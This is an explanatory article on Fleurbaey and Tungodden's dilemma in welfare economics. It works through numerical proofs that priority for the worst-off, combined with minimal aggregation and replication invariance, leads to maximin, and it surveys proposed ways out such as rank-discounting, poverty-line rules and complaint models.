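# Fleurbaey and Tungodden's dilemma: the tyranny of aggregation and the tyranny of non-aggregation

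## The two tyrannies and the rules that lead to them

Fleurbaey and Tungodden's dilemma is a result in welfare economics, the part of economics that ranks social outcomes as better or worse. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden opened *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) by asking whether tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. Many people want to say no. Fleurbaey and Tungodden proved that this answer, together with some standard conditions, leads to a position that is about as hard to accept. The worst-off person must then have absolute priority, even when a tiny gain to that person means large losses for any number of others.

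Fleurbaey studied philosophy as well as economics. While writing and publishing the paper, he was a research director at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, based at Université Paris Descartes. Since 2020 he has combined a CNRS post with a professorship at the Paris School of Economics, according to Fleurbaey (2025), *Curriculum Vitae*. Tungodden is a professor at NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics in Bergen, and directs its research centre FAIR, according to NHH's *Receives ERC funding for the second time*. They first circulated the result in December 2006 as NHH discussion paper 2006:39. In that version, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2006) wrote of a "trifle gain", and their abstract presented absolute priority as following from the answer "no" alone. The published abstract is more careful and names a further condition, replication invariance, which requires a ranking to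 stay the same when every person in both outcomes is copied the same number of times. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) published the final version in *Economic Theory*, volume 44, issue 3, pages 399–414. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne had already published a companion article for philosophers in 2009, *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, in which they reworked the theorem and looked for ways around it.

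### Four rules for ranking distributions

Fleurbaey and Tungodden rank distributions. A distribution lists the well-being level of everyone in a population. In (10; 100, 100), for example, one person has 10 and two people have 100. The semicolon separates the worst-off person from the rest. It makes no difference which person has which level.

The numbers measure well-being, not money, on a scale that allows comparison between people. Fleurbaey and colleagues made this strong assumption on purpose, because full measurability and comparability make a satisfactory rule easier to find. An impossibility result that holds even then is more significant than one that might only reflect a lack of information. They also assumed that the ranking depends only on the distribution of well-being, which leaves out consent and rights. They did not believe this of morality in general, but thought that the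 conflict would still arise among options that violate nobody's rights.

Utilitarianism ranks distributions of a fixed population by total well-being. Prioritarianism also adds up, but it gives each extra unit of well-being less weight the better off its recipient is. Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, write such rules with a function φ that transforms each person's well-being before the addition. For a fixed population of n people, the rule ranks distributions by

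φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ),

where φ always rises but rises ever more slowly. If φ is the square root, lifting someone from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum, and lifting someone from 99 to 100 adds about 0.05. The idea owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains, would favour the worse-off because they are badly off and not because others are doing better.

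Prioritarians hold that a unit of well-being matters more when it goes to someone who has little of it. This view is easy to confuse with the point that a pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Utilitarians accept that point too, since it is about how money turns into well-being.

Maximin compares distributions only by how well off their worst-off person is, without adding up everyone's well-being. Economists began to take the rule seriously after John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they were slow to notice that Rawls had applied his principle to "primary goods" and not to well-being. Leximin adds a way to break ties. If the worst-off people are equally well off, it compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. For example, maximin ranks neither (10; 50, 100) nor (10; 60, 70) above the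 other. Leximin ranks (10; 60, 70) higher because 60 exceeds 50, even though the total is lower by 20.

### The same population under each rule

Suppose one person is at 10 and a great many people are at 100. A policy would lower the worst-off person to 5 and raise each of the others to 100.00001. The worst-off person would lose half of what they have, and the others would not notice their gains.

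For a utilitarian the only open matter is the size of the crowd. The loss is 5 and each gain is 0.00001, so the policy is an improvement as soon as there are more than 500,000 others. Prioritarianism with square-root weights is more protective. The worst-off person's weighted loss is √10 − √5, or about 0.926, and each of the others contributes a weighted gain of about 0.0000005. Dividing one by the other gives roughly 1.85 million. Above that number the policy is again an improvement, and the worst-off person has gained nothing from the extra weight except a larger crowd on the other side. Other functions move the threshold further out:

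| Rule | Weight of a small gain at 10, relative to the same gain at 100 | Number of others above which the policy is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 1 | 500,000 |
| Prioritarianism, φ(x) = √x | 3.2 | about 1.85 million |
| Prioritarianism, φ(x) = log x | 10 | about 6.9 million |
| Prioritarianism, φ(x) = −1/x | 100 | about 100 million |
| Maximin and leximin | unlimited | never |

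Every choice of φ leaves a finite threshold, equal to (φ(10) − φ(5)) / (φ(100.00001) − φ(100)). The numerator is finite because the weights are finite, and the denominator is positive because φ is strictly increasing, so a large enough crowd always exceeds the threshold. Fleurbaey and colleagues object that, under prioritarianism, any benefit to a person in abject poverty, no matter how large, is outweighed by arbitrarily small benefits to enough extremely affluent people.

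Maximin and leximin forbid the policy for a crowd of any size, since 5 is less than 10. A different proposal for the same population, now with a million people at 100, would raise the worst-off person from 10 to 10.01 and lower each of the million from 100 to 11. Under maximin this is an improvement, and would be even if the million were a billion, because the losers stay above 10.01 and nothing else about them affects the comparison. A utilitarian would reject the proposal even if only one person lost this much, because a loss of 89 is far larger than a gain of 0.01. Square-root weights give the same result.

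Very steep weights, between the square root and maximin, can produce both tyrannies at once. With φ(x) = −1/x²⁰⁰, the policy that halves the worst-off person's well-being becomes an improvement only when the crowd reaches about 10²⁶⁵, which is too large to matter in practice. But the same function also favours giving the worst-off person their extra 0.01 even when as many as 34 million people drop from 100 to 11.

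The tyranny of aggregation is imposing a large loss on the worst-off because tiny gains to enough well-off people add up to more. Utilitarianism and every form of prioritarianism permit this. The tyranny of non-aggregation is imposing large losses on any number of well-off people for a tiny gain to the worst-off, which maximin and leximin permit. Economists also call the first "mob tyranny" and the second "individual tyranny". Asheim and Zuber use similar language when they describe the choice as one between two dictatorships, in which either a single worst-off person or an unboundedly large group of better-off people dictates the ranking.

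### Jones in the transmitter room

The best-known intuition against adding up small losses comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has been pinned under electrical equipment in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by taking the station off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left to play. Waiting until the match ends would not make his injury worse, but the shocks would continue for that hour. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free Jones at once, however many people are watching, be it one million, five million or a hundred million. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles* (Sakamoto 2023) reproduces the passage.

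With a hundred million viewers, the missed football comes to 25 million hours, or about 2,850 years, against one hour of agony. Anyone who simply adds up the hours must accept that some audience is large enough to justify leaving Jones where he is. A utilitarian can accept this and reply that intuition is unreliable for numbers this large, because nobody can picture a hundred million disappointments and so people count them as one. Fleurbaey and colleagues examined what remains possible for those who want limits on aggregation. They granted that many people reject such limits, and did not try to refute the utilitarian reply.

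Sakamoto gives a less dramatic example with the same structure, a very expensive drug that greatly improves the lives of a few patients with an intractable disease. Society can spread the cost so thinly that each person loses only a little. He also finds the tyranny of non-aggregation hard to accept in practice, since few people would want everyone to suffer huge losses to raise the living standards of the poor by a tiny amount. He worries about stability too, because a majority that must make great sacrifices for one individual's small gain may drive that individual out.

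Jones need not be the worst-off person, however, and may have a better life overall than most of the people watching the match. Scanlon's verdict depends on the gap between what Jones suffers and what any one viewer would lose, not on how well off Jones is overall. Fleurbaey and Tungodden's own condition, Minimal Non-Aggregation, is much weaker. It requires that a large enough gain to a very badly off worst-off person justify a small enough loss to each of the best-off, however many they are. If someone elsewhere in the population is at 3 while Jones is at 5, the condition does not apply to his rescue.

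Sakamoto objects that a condition about only the worst-off person misses Scanlon's problem, because the claims of other people in poverty deserve protection too. The condition's narrowness is an advantage in an impossibility proof, because if no acceptable rule can give even the worst-off person this modest protection, none can give the wider protection that Scanlon wants. But the objection is serious for someone designing a rule, since a rule could meet the condition and still leave Jones under the equipment until the match ends.

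### The hope for a moderate rule

Fleurbaey and colleagues assumed that neither utilitarianism nor leximin is plausible, and it is natural to look for a rule in between. Such a rule would forbid lowering the worst-off person from 10 to 5 so that others could have 100.00001 instead of 100, however many others there were. It would also forbid lowering a million people from 100 to 11 so that the worst-off person could have 10.01. These two requirements seem compatible because they concern gains and losses of quite different sizes. The rule could draw its line anywhere in the wide range of cases between them, perhaps ignoring numbers when each well-off person has almost nothing at stake and counting them when each has a lot.

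In his 2016 lecture *Whither Social Choice?*, Fleurbaey listed "Maximin or not maximin?" among five puzzles for his field, next to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that individual preferences cannot be combined into a social ranking. It is a puzzle because a few conditions that utilitarianism, prioritarianism, maximin and leximin all meet together exclude every moderate rule, even though such a rule seems to need only careful design.

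## Why avoiding one tyranny leads to the other

Six conditions together exclude every moderate rule. Two express what people want from such a rule. Minimal Non-Aggregation limits what the worst-off must give up for a crowd, and Minimal Aggregation limits what a crowd must give up for them. The other four are ordinary requirements of consistency, efficiency and fairness that all the standard rules meet.

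### The six conditions

In what follows, x is the distribution before a change and y the distribution after it.

Asheim and Zuber give the exact form of Minimal Non-Aggregation, Fleurbaey and Tungodden's modest protection for the worst-off. There are two well-being levels, p and a higher level r, and two amounts, a gain G and a smaller loss L, that work for populations of every size. The change from x to y does not make things worse if

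- one of the worst-off people in x, who has at most p, gains at least G, and
- everyone else whose level changes is among the best-off both before and after, starts from at least r, and loses at most L.

The condition requires G and L to be fixed first and then to work for any number of people. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism fail it because, under both, the losses of enough people outweigh the worst-off person's gain. Maximin and leximin meet it.

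The condition is otherwise very weak, since the level p can be abject poverty, r great wealth, and L a billionth of a unit. Someone might object that only a large enough group of worst-off people, not a single person, deserves this priority. Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that this makes no difference if we assume Replication Invariance, since copying the population a hundred times turns a gain to one person into a gain to a hundred.

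Minimal Aggregation requires that, for at least one population size, large enough gains to everyone else justify a small enough loss to one person. More precisely, for every distribution x of that size, there are a gain g and a smaller loss l such that things do not get worse when one person loses at most l and everyone else gains at least g. These amounts may depend on x, so the permitted loss can be minute when the loser is very poor. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism meet the condition. Maximin and leximin fail it because the loser may be the worst-off person, and then no gain to the others can make up for the loss. Sakamoto thinks a satisfactory rule should aggregate much more than this, and for all population sizes.

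Replication Invariance, the copying condition, means that x is at least as good as y exactly when k copies of x are at least as good as k copies of y, for every positive whole number k. For example, if (1; 5) is at least as good as (2; 3), then (1, 1, 1; 5, 5, 5) is at least as good as (2, 2, 2; 3, 3, 3). Each comparison is between distributions for populations of the same size.

Under weak Pareto, y is better than x if everyone has more in y. The principle does not apply if even one person does not gain.

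Under the Pigou–Dalton condition, transferring some amount from a better-off to a worse-off person does not make a distribution worse if the giver ends up at least as well off as the receiver and nobody else's level changes. Going from (0; 5, 9) to (2; 5, 7) is such a transfer.

Transitivity requires that if y is at least as good as x, and a third distribution z is at least as good as y, then z is at least as good as x.

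### The conflict among five hundred people

Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate the proof with numbers. Suppose that priority for the worst-off means that a gain of 2 or more for them justifies a loss of up to 1 for each of the best-off, when the worst-off are below 10 and the best-off are above 80. Suppose also that, in a population of five, gains of at least 50 to four people justify a loss of less than 5 to the fifth.

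At the start, 100 people are at 0 and 400 people are at 200. Each round raises one of the people at 0 to 3 and lowers each of the 400 rich people by 1.

| Rounds completed | The 100 poor people | The 400 rich people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all at 0 | 200 |
| 1 | one at 3, 99 at 0 | 199 |
| 2 | two at 3, 98 at 0 | 198 |
| 50 | 50 at 3, 50 at 0 | 150 |
| 100 | all at 3 | 100 |

Every round is an improvement by Minimal Non-Aggregation, since one of the worst-off gains 3 and each of the best-off loses 1. The final distribution is therefore better than the original by transitivity. The original is 100 copies of (0; 200, 200, 200, 200) and the final distribution is 100 copies of (3; 100, 100, 100, 100), so Replication Invariance ranks (3; 100, 100, 100, 100) above (0; 200, 200, 200, 200). Minimal Aggregation implies the opposite ranking, because four people gain 100 each when one person loses 3.

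In this version of the proof, both main conditions require that a change make things better, whereas the 2010 paper required only that it not make them worse. The stronger wording let Fleurbaey and colleagues drop Weak Pareto and replace transitivity with acyclicity, which only forbids a circle in which each distribution is better than the one before. With the weaker wording, the two five-person distributions might be equally good, and Weak Pareto is needed to rule out the tie. Everyone is better off in (4; 101, 101, 101, 101) than in (3; 100, 100, 100, 100), which is at least as good as (0; 200, 200, 200, 200), so the first distribution is strictly better than the last. Yet Minimal Aggregation makes the last at least as good as the first, since a loss of 4 and gains of 99 are within its limits.

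A rule that never takes more than 1 from anyone at a time ends up taking 100 because, in the large population, each rich person loses 1 for each of 100 poor people. The population of five has only one poor person, so the whole loss of 100 is for that person's gain.

In a single round, the rich lose 400 units in total and one poor person gains 3, so about 133 units are lost for each unit gained. The ratio is the same in the move from (0; 200, 200, 200, 200) to (3; 100, 100, 100, 100), where four people lose 400 units in total and one gains 3. The loss looks harmless in the large population because it is spread so thinly. Replication Invariance applies the same ratio to a small population, where only four people share the loss.

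Minimal Non-Aggregation does not limit this ratio, because it applies to any number of rich people. With 10,000 copies there are 10,000 poor people to help, so the rich could start at 10,100 and still finish at 100. This means (3; 100, 100, 100, 100) is better than (0; 10,100, 10,100, 10,100, 10,100). With a million copies, the rich could start at 1,000,100. The permitted loss has no limit, as long as the rich stay above 80.

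A ranking of distributions does not depend on how people reached their levels. After 50 rounds the rich are at 150, and the ranking must treat them exactly like people who have always been there. So the rounds cannot be halted on the ground that the rich have already given up enough.

### When only large gains count

The numbers above make the conflict easy to produce, because aggregation permitted a loss of up to 5, while the priority for the worst-off began with gains of 2. Someone could try to avoid the conflict by setting the largest permitted loss below the smallest gain that has priority.

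Fleurbaey and colleagues close this gap in two ways. The first is to strengthen the priority condition, so that every gain to the worst-off, however small, justifies some smaller loss to any number of the best-off. The 500-person argument then works for any loss that aggregation permits. The second is to leave the smallest gain fixed and add the Pigou–Dalton condition, which allows a large gain to one person to be turned into small gains to many.

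Suppose that when the poor are below 20 and the rich above 150, only a gain of 10 or more to one worst-off person justifies a loss of 1 to each of the best-off. Aggregation permits the change from (10; 200, 200, 200, 200) to (9; 250, 250, 250, 250). The worst-off person's loss of 1 is far too small for the priority condition to apply to it directly.

We now copy both distributions 1,000 times, which gives 1,000 poor and 4,000 rich people. By Replication Invariance, the change is still acceptable, and it leaves the poor at 9 and the rich at 250. We then raise one poor person from 9 to 19 and lower every rich person by 1. The person at 19 gives 0.01 to each of the 999 other poor people, which leaves all 1,000 at 9.01. By the Pigou–Dalton condition, none of these transfers makes things worse. We repeat these steps until each rich person has lost 51.

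| Stage | 1,000 poor people | 4,000 rich people |
|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 10 | 200 |
| After the change that aggregation permits | 9 | 250 |
| After 1 round | 9.01 | 249 |
| After 51 rounds | 9.51 | 199 |

No step made things worse, so by transitivity the last distribution is at least as good as the original. But everyone is worse off in the last distribution, the poor by 0.49 and the rich by 1, so by Weak Pareto it is worse than the original.

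The proof needs the transfers. Without them, 51 rounds would leave 51 poor people at 19 and 949 at 9. Those 51 people would be better off than at the start, so Weak Pareto would not apply. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule that meets every condition except Pigou–Dalton, so the proof cannot omit that condition.

The argument would work with 511 copies instead of a thousand, because the 51 gains add up to 510 units and the poor must end up with less than 1 extra unit each. If the permitted losses to the rich were smaller, it would take more rounds and a larger population.

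### Worst-off before the gain or after it

Both proofs rely on a version of Minimal Non-Aggregation in which the person who gains must be among the worst-off before the gain but need not be afterwards. In the 500-person sequence, for example, each person who rises to 3 leaves others behind at 0. Asheim and Zuber state the condition this way. Sakamoto's formula requires the gainer to be the worst-off after the gain, but people in his proofs also rise past others who are still at the bottom.

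The difference is substantive, because the impossibility disappears if one takes the formula literally. Consider a rule that adds the lowest level in a distribution to the average level. If a worst-off person gains 10 and is still the worst-off, the lowest level rises by 10. Losses of 1 to everyone else lower the average by less than 1, however many people there are, so the rule counts the change as an improvement. The rule also meets Minimal Aggregation. In a population of five, if one person loses 1 and the other four gain 50 each, the lowest level falls by at most 1 and the average rises by nearly 40. The rule meets the four remaining conditions as well.

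The rule fails only when the condition protects a worst-off person who is tied with others at the lowest level. Suppose two people are at 0 and a million are at 200. Raising one of the two to 10 leaves the lowest level at 0. If each of the million loses 1, the average falls by almost 1, and the rule rejects the change. Even if each person lost less, the rule would still reject the change if enough people bore the loss.

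Fleurbaey and colleagues mention another impossibility result by Fleurbaey and Tungodden, about a person who is alone at the bottom and remains there after gaining. It replaces Replication Invariance with Reinforcement, which requires that if distribution y is better than x, it remains better when one person who was better off in x is removed from both. If a change was good on balance despite someone's loss, it should not become bad when that person is removed.

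The rule that adds the lowest level to the average violates this condition. It ranks (2; 19.9, 13) above (0; 20, 20), since the lowest level is 2 higher and the average only 1.7 lower. Without the person who lost 0.1, it ranks (2; 13) below (0; 20), because the lowest level is still 2 higher but the average is now 2.5 lower. Like Replication Invariance, Reinforcement connects judgements about populations of different sizes, but without copying anyone, so the dilemma does not depend on copying alone.

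### From the impossibility to maximin

A rule that satisfies Minimal Non-Aggregation and the four background conditions must violate Minimal Aggregation, so in some cases it does not allow even a minute loss to one person for the sake of huge gains to all the others. But it need not favor the worst-off person in every comparison, as maximin does, so the impossibility alone is not an argument for maximin.

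Suppose a rule sets a poverty line at 20, first minimises the total amount by which people fall short of it, and uses total well-being only to break ties. If the poor are well below the line, and the rich are so far above it that a small loss leaves them there, any gain to a poor person reduces the total shortfall and so takes priority over the loss to the rich. The rule therefore meets Minimal Non-Aggregation with its fixed levels p and r. But it is not maximin, because it ranks (5; 15, 100), where the total shortfall is 20, above (6; 10, 100), where it is 24, although the worst-off person has less in the first. Sakamoto likewise observes that a sufficientarian rule, which gives priority to bringing people up to a sufficient level, can meet a non-aggregation condition with thresholds while violating the aggregation principle.

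Fleurbaey and colleagues go further and claim that a rule of this kind satisfies a priority condition with no fixed thresholds. That cannot be right, because when nobody is below the line, the rule adds up gains and losses, so tiny losses to enough people at 100 outweigh any gain to a worst-off person at 50.

Maximin follows if we remove the thresholds. The priority condition must then hold whatever the levels of the worst-off and the others, and every gain to the worst-off, however small, must justify some loss to any number of better-off people. *Population-adjusted egalitarianism* (Zuber 2018) gives a short proof from a condition of this kind. We can apply its method to the proposal to lower a million people from 100 to 11 in order to raise the worst-off person from 10 to 10.01.

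1. Replace the existing distribution with one that is slightly better for everyone, in which the worst-off person has 10.002 and the million others have 101.
2. Suppose that a gain of 0.006 to a worst-off person justifies a loss of 0.001 to each of the others, however many they are. Make 90,991 copies of the population. Raise the 90,991 worst-off people one after another to 10.008, each time lowering all the others by 0.001. The others end up at 10.009.
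3. By Replication Invariance, one person at 10.008 and a million at 10.009 are at least as good as one person at 10.002 and a million at 101.
4. The proposal gives everyone more than the distribution reached in this way. By Weak Pareto and transitivity, it is better than the existing distribution.

A similar argument shows that when two distributions of the same population have different lowest levels, the one with the higher lowest level always ranks higher. The argument requires only that it not matter who has which level and that there be room for a few intermediate levels. When the lowest levels are equal, the argument does not determine the ranking, so both maximin and leximin remain possible. Zuber obtains maximin by adding continuity, which rules out sudden reversals in the ranking when well-being changes very slightly.

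The version without thresholds is much more demanding than the one behind the impossibility. It protects a worst-off millionaire even when that means small losses for any number of slightly richer millionaires. Fleurbaey and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem implausible, so they weakened the condition for their later results. Someone who objects only to sacrificing the very poor for the very rich has to give up Minimal Aggregation or one of the background conditions, but has no reason yet to accept maximin.

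Zuber also reaches maximin from a principle that seems to support aggregation. It requires a limited sacrifice from one best-off person whenever a large enough number of worse-off people gain, even if each gains very little. Suppose the sacrifice is 1 and the required number is 1,000. A gain of 0.01 to each of 1,000 people then justifies a loss of 1. But that gain can be split into 100 successive gains of 0.0001, each justifying a loss of 1, so it also justifies a total loss of 100. Splitting the gain more finely justifies even larger losses, as long as the best-off person remains at least as well off as the others.

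Sakamoto proves a sharper theorem about leximin. His Strong Non-Aggregation condition says that for every gain there is some smaller loss such that anyone may receive the gain even if any number of other people each suffer that loss, provided that they remain better off than the gainer. The condition isn't limited to gains for the worst-off, and it uses no thresholds. Leximin is the only rule for populations of a fixed size that satisfies this condition, Replication Invariance, anonymity and strong Pareto. Anonymity means that it makes no difference which person has which level, and strong Pareto means that a change is an improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses.

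Sakamoto's proof uses the same copying method. If the worst-off people are equally well off in two distributions, he leaves them as they are and applies the argument to the next position. This gives leximin's way of breaking ties, whereas Zuber's continuity condition makes the distributions equally good. Sakamoto does not need the Pigou–Dalton condition or the assumption that the rule can compare every pair of distributions.

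Sakamoto also offers an intuitive explanation of why Replication Invariance has such drastic effects. Under this condition, one person's ordinary contribution to the value of a distribution must shrink in proportion to the size of the population. In a population of a million, it is about a millionth of the whole. As the population grows, no finite weight can protect one person against everyone else, so protecting that person requires absolute priority.

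## Which condition could be given up

### Dropping Replication Invariance

A rule that violates Replication Invariance can keep one person's contribution large as the population grows. Fleurbaey and Tungodden's example is the geometric Gini, which adds up well-being with weights that double at each step down the ranking. The best-off person has weight 1, the next person 2, the next 4, and so on. The worst-off person's weight is always greater than everyone else's combined, so a gain of 1 to that person justifies a loss of 1 to each of the others, however many they are, as long as the person remains the worst-off. The rule also aggregates, since things get better in a population of any size if the worst-off person loses 1 and everyone else gains 3.

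The drawback of the geometric Gini is that copying the population can reverse its ranking of two distributions. Fleurbaey and colleagues compare (3, 10) with (5, 5). The rule gives the first 16 and the second 15, so (3, 10) is better. But (3, 3, 10, 10) gets 66 and (5, 5, 5, 5) gets 75, so the order reverses. The same reversal occurs with the distributions from the 500-person argument. Among five people, the rule ranks (0; 200, 200, 200, 200) above (3; 100, 100, 100, 100), but at six copies it ranks them the other way. If six identical islands have five people each, the rule ranks the more unequal distribution higher for each island alone but lower for all six together, although nobody's situation has changed.

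The reversal occurs because priority for the worst-off grows with the population. The worst-off person has twice the weight of the best-off in a population of two, and more than 500,000 times the weight in a population of twenty. Fleurbaey and colleagues suggested accepting this because a given degree of inequality may be more alarming in a large population, where more people suffer from it. But the number of people who benefit from it grows in the same proportion, and Fleurbaey and colleagues doubted that dropping the condition was promising. Fleurbaey still listed dropping it as an option in his 2016 lecture.

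He also named another drawback, which is that rules of this kind are not separable, so people unaffected by a choice can change how its options are ranked. Under the geometric Gini, going from (10, 50) to (9, 53) is an improvement. If two bystanders are at 20 throughout, the same change makes things worse, because the gainer is now fourth from the bottom instead of second and so has less relative weight. Fleurbaey concluded that giving up separability means evaluating the whole human population for every policy, and he proposed looking for approximations that work for small, local changes.

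Sakamoto raises a different objection to the wider family of rank-discounted rules that Asheim and Zuber defend. These rules divide the weight by a fixed factor at each step up the ranking, and may also transform well-being as prioritarians do. The geometric Gini uses a factor of 2. Sakamoto considers a factor of only 1.01, with a square-root transformation of well-being and a population of a million. Suppose one person is at 90, 999 people are at 100, and the remaining 999,000 are at 300. By this rule, it would be better for everyone to be at 100, even though one person would gain 10 and 999,000 people would lose 200 each.

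With that factor, the weights of everyone else can never add up to more than 100 times the weight of the worst-off person. This limit protects the worst-off person from a crowd of any size, but it also makes nearly everyone in a large population count for almost nothing. In the example, the weights of the 999,000 people add up to less than one two-hundredth of the worst-off person's. With a factor closer to 1, the same problem arises at larger population sizes.

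### Aggregating only below a poverty line

Minimal Aggregation applies even when the person who loses is desperately poor and all the gainers are extremely rich. Fleurbaey and colleagues therefore consider requiring aggregation only when the gainers stay below some fixed level, such as the minimum for a decent life. This removes the impossibility. The poverty-line rule from the previous section, which first minimises total shortfall and then maximises total well-being, meets the weakened condition. The rule measures each person's shortfall in prioritarian units, so with a line at 4 and square-root weights, someone at 1 has a shortfall of √4 − √1 = 1.

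However, no loss above the line can outweigh a gain below it. Suppose the line is at 20, one person is at 19 and a million people are at 1,000. The rule would favor lowering the million to exactly 20 to raise the one person to 19.01. Fleurbaey and colleagues accept that this is controversial, since many people think large losses above the line should carry some weight. A defender could answer that people at 20 still have a decent life, while the person at 19 does not. That answer is more convincing for large gains than for a gain of 0.01 that leaves its recipient below the line.

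Among the poor, the rule has the opposite defect, because it lets someone fall from 10 to 5 if enough people at 19 each gain a hundred-thousandth of a unit. Fleurbaey and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this by applying leximin below the line and prioritarianism above it. But then the slightest gain to the poorest justifies large losses to any number of other poor people, provided those people stay better off than the gainer.

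### Pairwise complaints and circular rankings

Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon proposed comparing outcomes by the complaints individuals could make. In the version that Fleurbaey and colleagues examine, a person's complaint against an outcome is how much worse off they would be in it than in the alternative, measured in prioritarian units. The better outcome is the one whose greatest complaint is smaller. If the greatest complaints are equal, the next greatest are compared.

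This model never adds complaints together, so it protects the worst-off from a crowd of people whose complaints are each tiny. It still meets Minimal Aggregation, because if each of the others stands to gain far more than one person would lose, any one of them has a greater complaint than the loser. Copying the population makes no difference either, since the greatest complaint stays the same size.

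The model fails because it can rank three distributions in a cycle. One example, using square-root weights, is A = (1, 1, 15), B = (1, 0, 17) and C = (0, 0, 25), with people listed in the same order in each.

| Comparison | Greatest complaint in the first distribution | Greatest complaint in the second distribution | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25, third person | 1, second person | A |
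| B and C | 0.88, third person | 1, first person | B |
| C and A | 1, first and second person | 1.13, third person | C |

The third person's loss is small enough to ignore in each of the first two comparisons, but not when the two losses are combined in the last comparison. Fleurbaey and colleagues regard acyclicity as a basic requirement and do not recommend giving it up. A cycle also gives no guidance to anyone who must choose among all three distributions, because whichever one they choose, another is better.

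### Choosing from a set of options

One response is to stop ranking outcomes and ask only which options are permissible in a given choice. This is not enough by itself, as Fleurbaey and colleagues show using the 100 rounds of the 500-person argument. Suppose someone can choose any stage of this sequence. The priority condition rules out each stage except the last because the next stage is available. Aggregation rules out the last because the original distribution is available, so no stage is permissible.

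If priority for the worst-off is required only in choices between two options, a different complaint rule can satisfy all the conditions. This rule measures each person's complaint against the best outcome that person could have in the whole set of options, and permits the option whose greatest complaint is smallest. In the choice among A, B and C, the third person could have had 25, so the greatest complaint in A is 1.13. The greatest complaint in both B and C is 1, but C has two complaints of that size and B has only one, so the rule selects B.

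For the 500 people, the rule stops after 45 rounds, with the rich at 155. If it went further, each rich person's complaint would exceed that of a poor person who is still at 0. Because the original distribution is still an option, the rich can object that they have already given up enough. If the decision-maker instead takes the rounds one at a time and chooses only between stopping and one more round, the comparison never includes what the rich had at the start, and the rule continues to the end. The result therefore depends on whether the decision-maker considers the same sacrifices together or separately.

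This dependence violates the condition Alpha, which requires that an option permissible in a larger set remain permissible in any smaller set that contains it. The rule permits B when A, B and C are available, but if C is removed it permits only A. Adding Alpha brings back the impossibility. Two of the 2009 article's three co-authors accept Alpha and so deny that the rule is a way out, since it is hard to see why an option that wins against two rivals should lose against one of them. The third thinks that Alpha is desirable but not compulsory, because other reasonable theories violate it. For example, someone might permit any option that is at least as good as the average of those available. Removing very bad options raises the average, so an option that was permissible may no longer be.

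The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve faces the same difficulty with Aggregate Relevant Claims, a form of limited aggregation that adds up only the claims that are strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. Unlike the complaint models, it lets numbers count when the claims are similar. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) starts from two common judgements. We ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, but we ought to save one person from death rather than any number of people from a very minor harm.

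Mann's *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (2022) shows how this produces a circle. Suppose we can save one life, prevent 100 serious injuries, or cure a million headaches. The injuries outweigh the life, the headaches outweigh the injuries, and the life outweighs the headaches, which are too minor to count against it. Voorhoeve judges relevance within the whole set of options, so the headaches don't count when a life is at stake, and we should prevent the injuries. If saving the life were not an option, we should cure the headaches. Voorhoeve replies to the charge that this violates Alpha by arguing that the available options change what it means to choose one of them, so curing headaches when one could have saved a life is a different act from curing them when nobody was dying.

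Mann accepts this reply but raises another problem. Suppose the options are to save one life, to prevent 1,000 serious injuries, or to prevent 999 injuries and also cure a million headaches. The last option wins against each of the others in a two-way choice. When all three are available, however, Voorhoeve's principle selects preventing the 1,000 injuries, because the presence of the life makes the headaches irrelevant. Yet nobody proposes to save the life, and the headaches seem to matter in choosing between the other two options.

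Another of her examples is more damaging to the proposal to measure complaints within a set of options. In the first option, one person is at 9.99999 and a million people are at 100. In the second, the one person is at 10 and the million are at 90. A third option would put the one person at 100 and kill the million. When the third option is available, the one person has a very large complaint under both of the others, but it is slightly smaller under the second. A rule that minimises the greatest complaint therefore chooses the second, which takes 10 units from each of a million people to give one person 0.00001. Adding an option that nobody would choose thus brings back the tyranny of non-aggregation.

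Mann prefers to judge relevance pair by pair. If one option survives every comparison, we should choose it. If three options form a circle, we should ask how much can be said for each against the one that defeats it. Saving the life still counts for something against the injuries, and so does preventing the 100 injuries against the headaches, but curing the headaches counts for nothing against the life. The injuries have the weightiest claim, so Mann also selects them, and her proposal violates Alpha in the same way as Voorhoeve's. Brown (2019) examines the same kind of view in *Is close enough good enough?* and would permit every option in such a circle. Mann objects that this would make it permissible to cure headaches while someone dies.

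Another objection to limited aggregation concerns what happens when groups are combined. Joe Horton argues that, on some versions, two groups that each lose to another group can win once the two losing groups are merged and the two winning groups are merged. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, disputes that Horton's dilemma is fatal.

### Accepting one of the tyrannies

Utilitarians and prioritarians can give up Minimal Non-Aggregation and keep the other conditions. The 500-person argument supports this choice. Every round seems fair, but if the final result is bad, some of the rounds must have been bad too. Since the rounds are all much alike, tiny losses must matter when enough people bear them. Prioritarians can also choose steeper weights. Fleurbaey lists strong inequality aversion in a population of limited size as another option, though very steep weights can produce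 both tyrannies at once.

Defenders of leximin would say that the result after 100 rounds is good, and give up Minimal Aggregation. Fleurbaey and colleagues admit that one may doubt whether taking something from a desperately poor person is ever an improvement when all the gainers are super-affluent. In his lecture, Fleurbaey listed two other theorems that lead to maximin, one about people with different preferences over several goods and the other about risk. Neither involves copying a population, so rejecting Replication Invariance does not answer every argument for maximin. But both theorems rely on further conditions that one could weaken.

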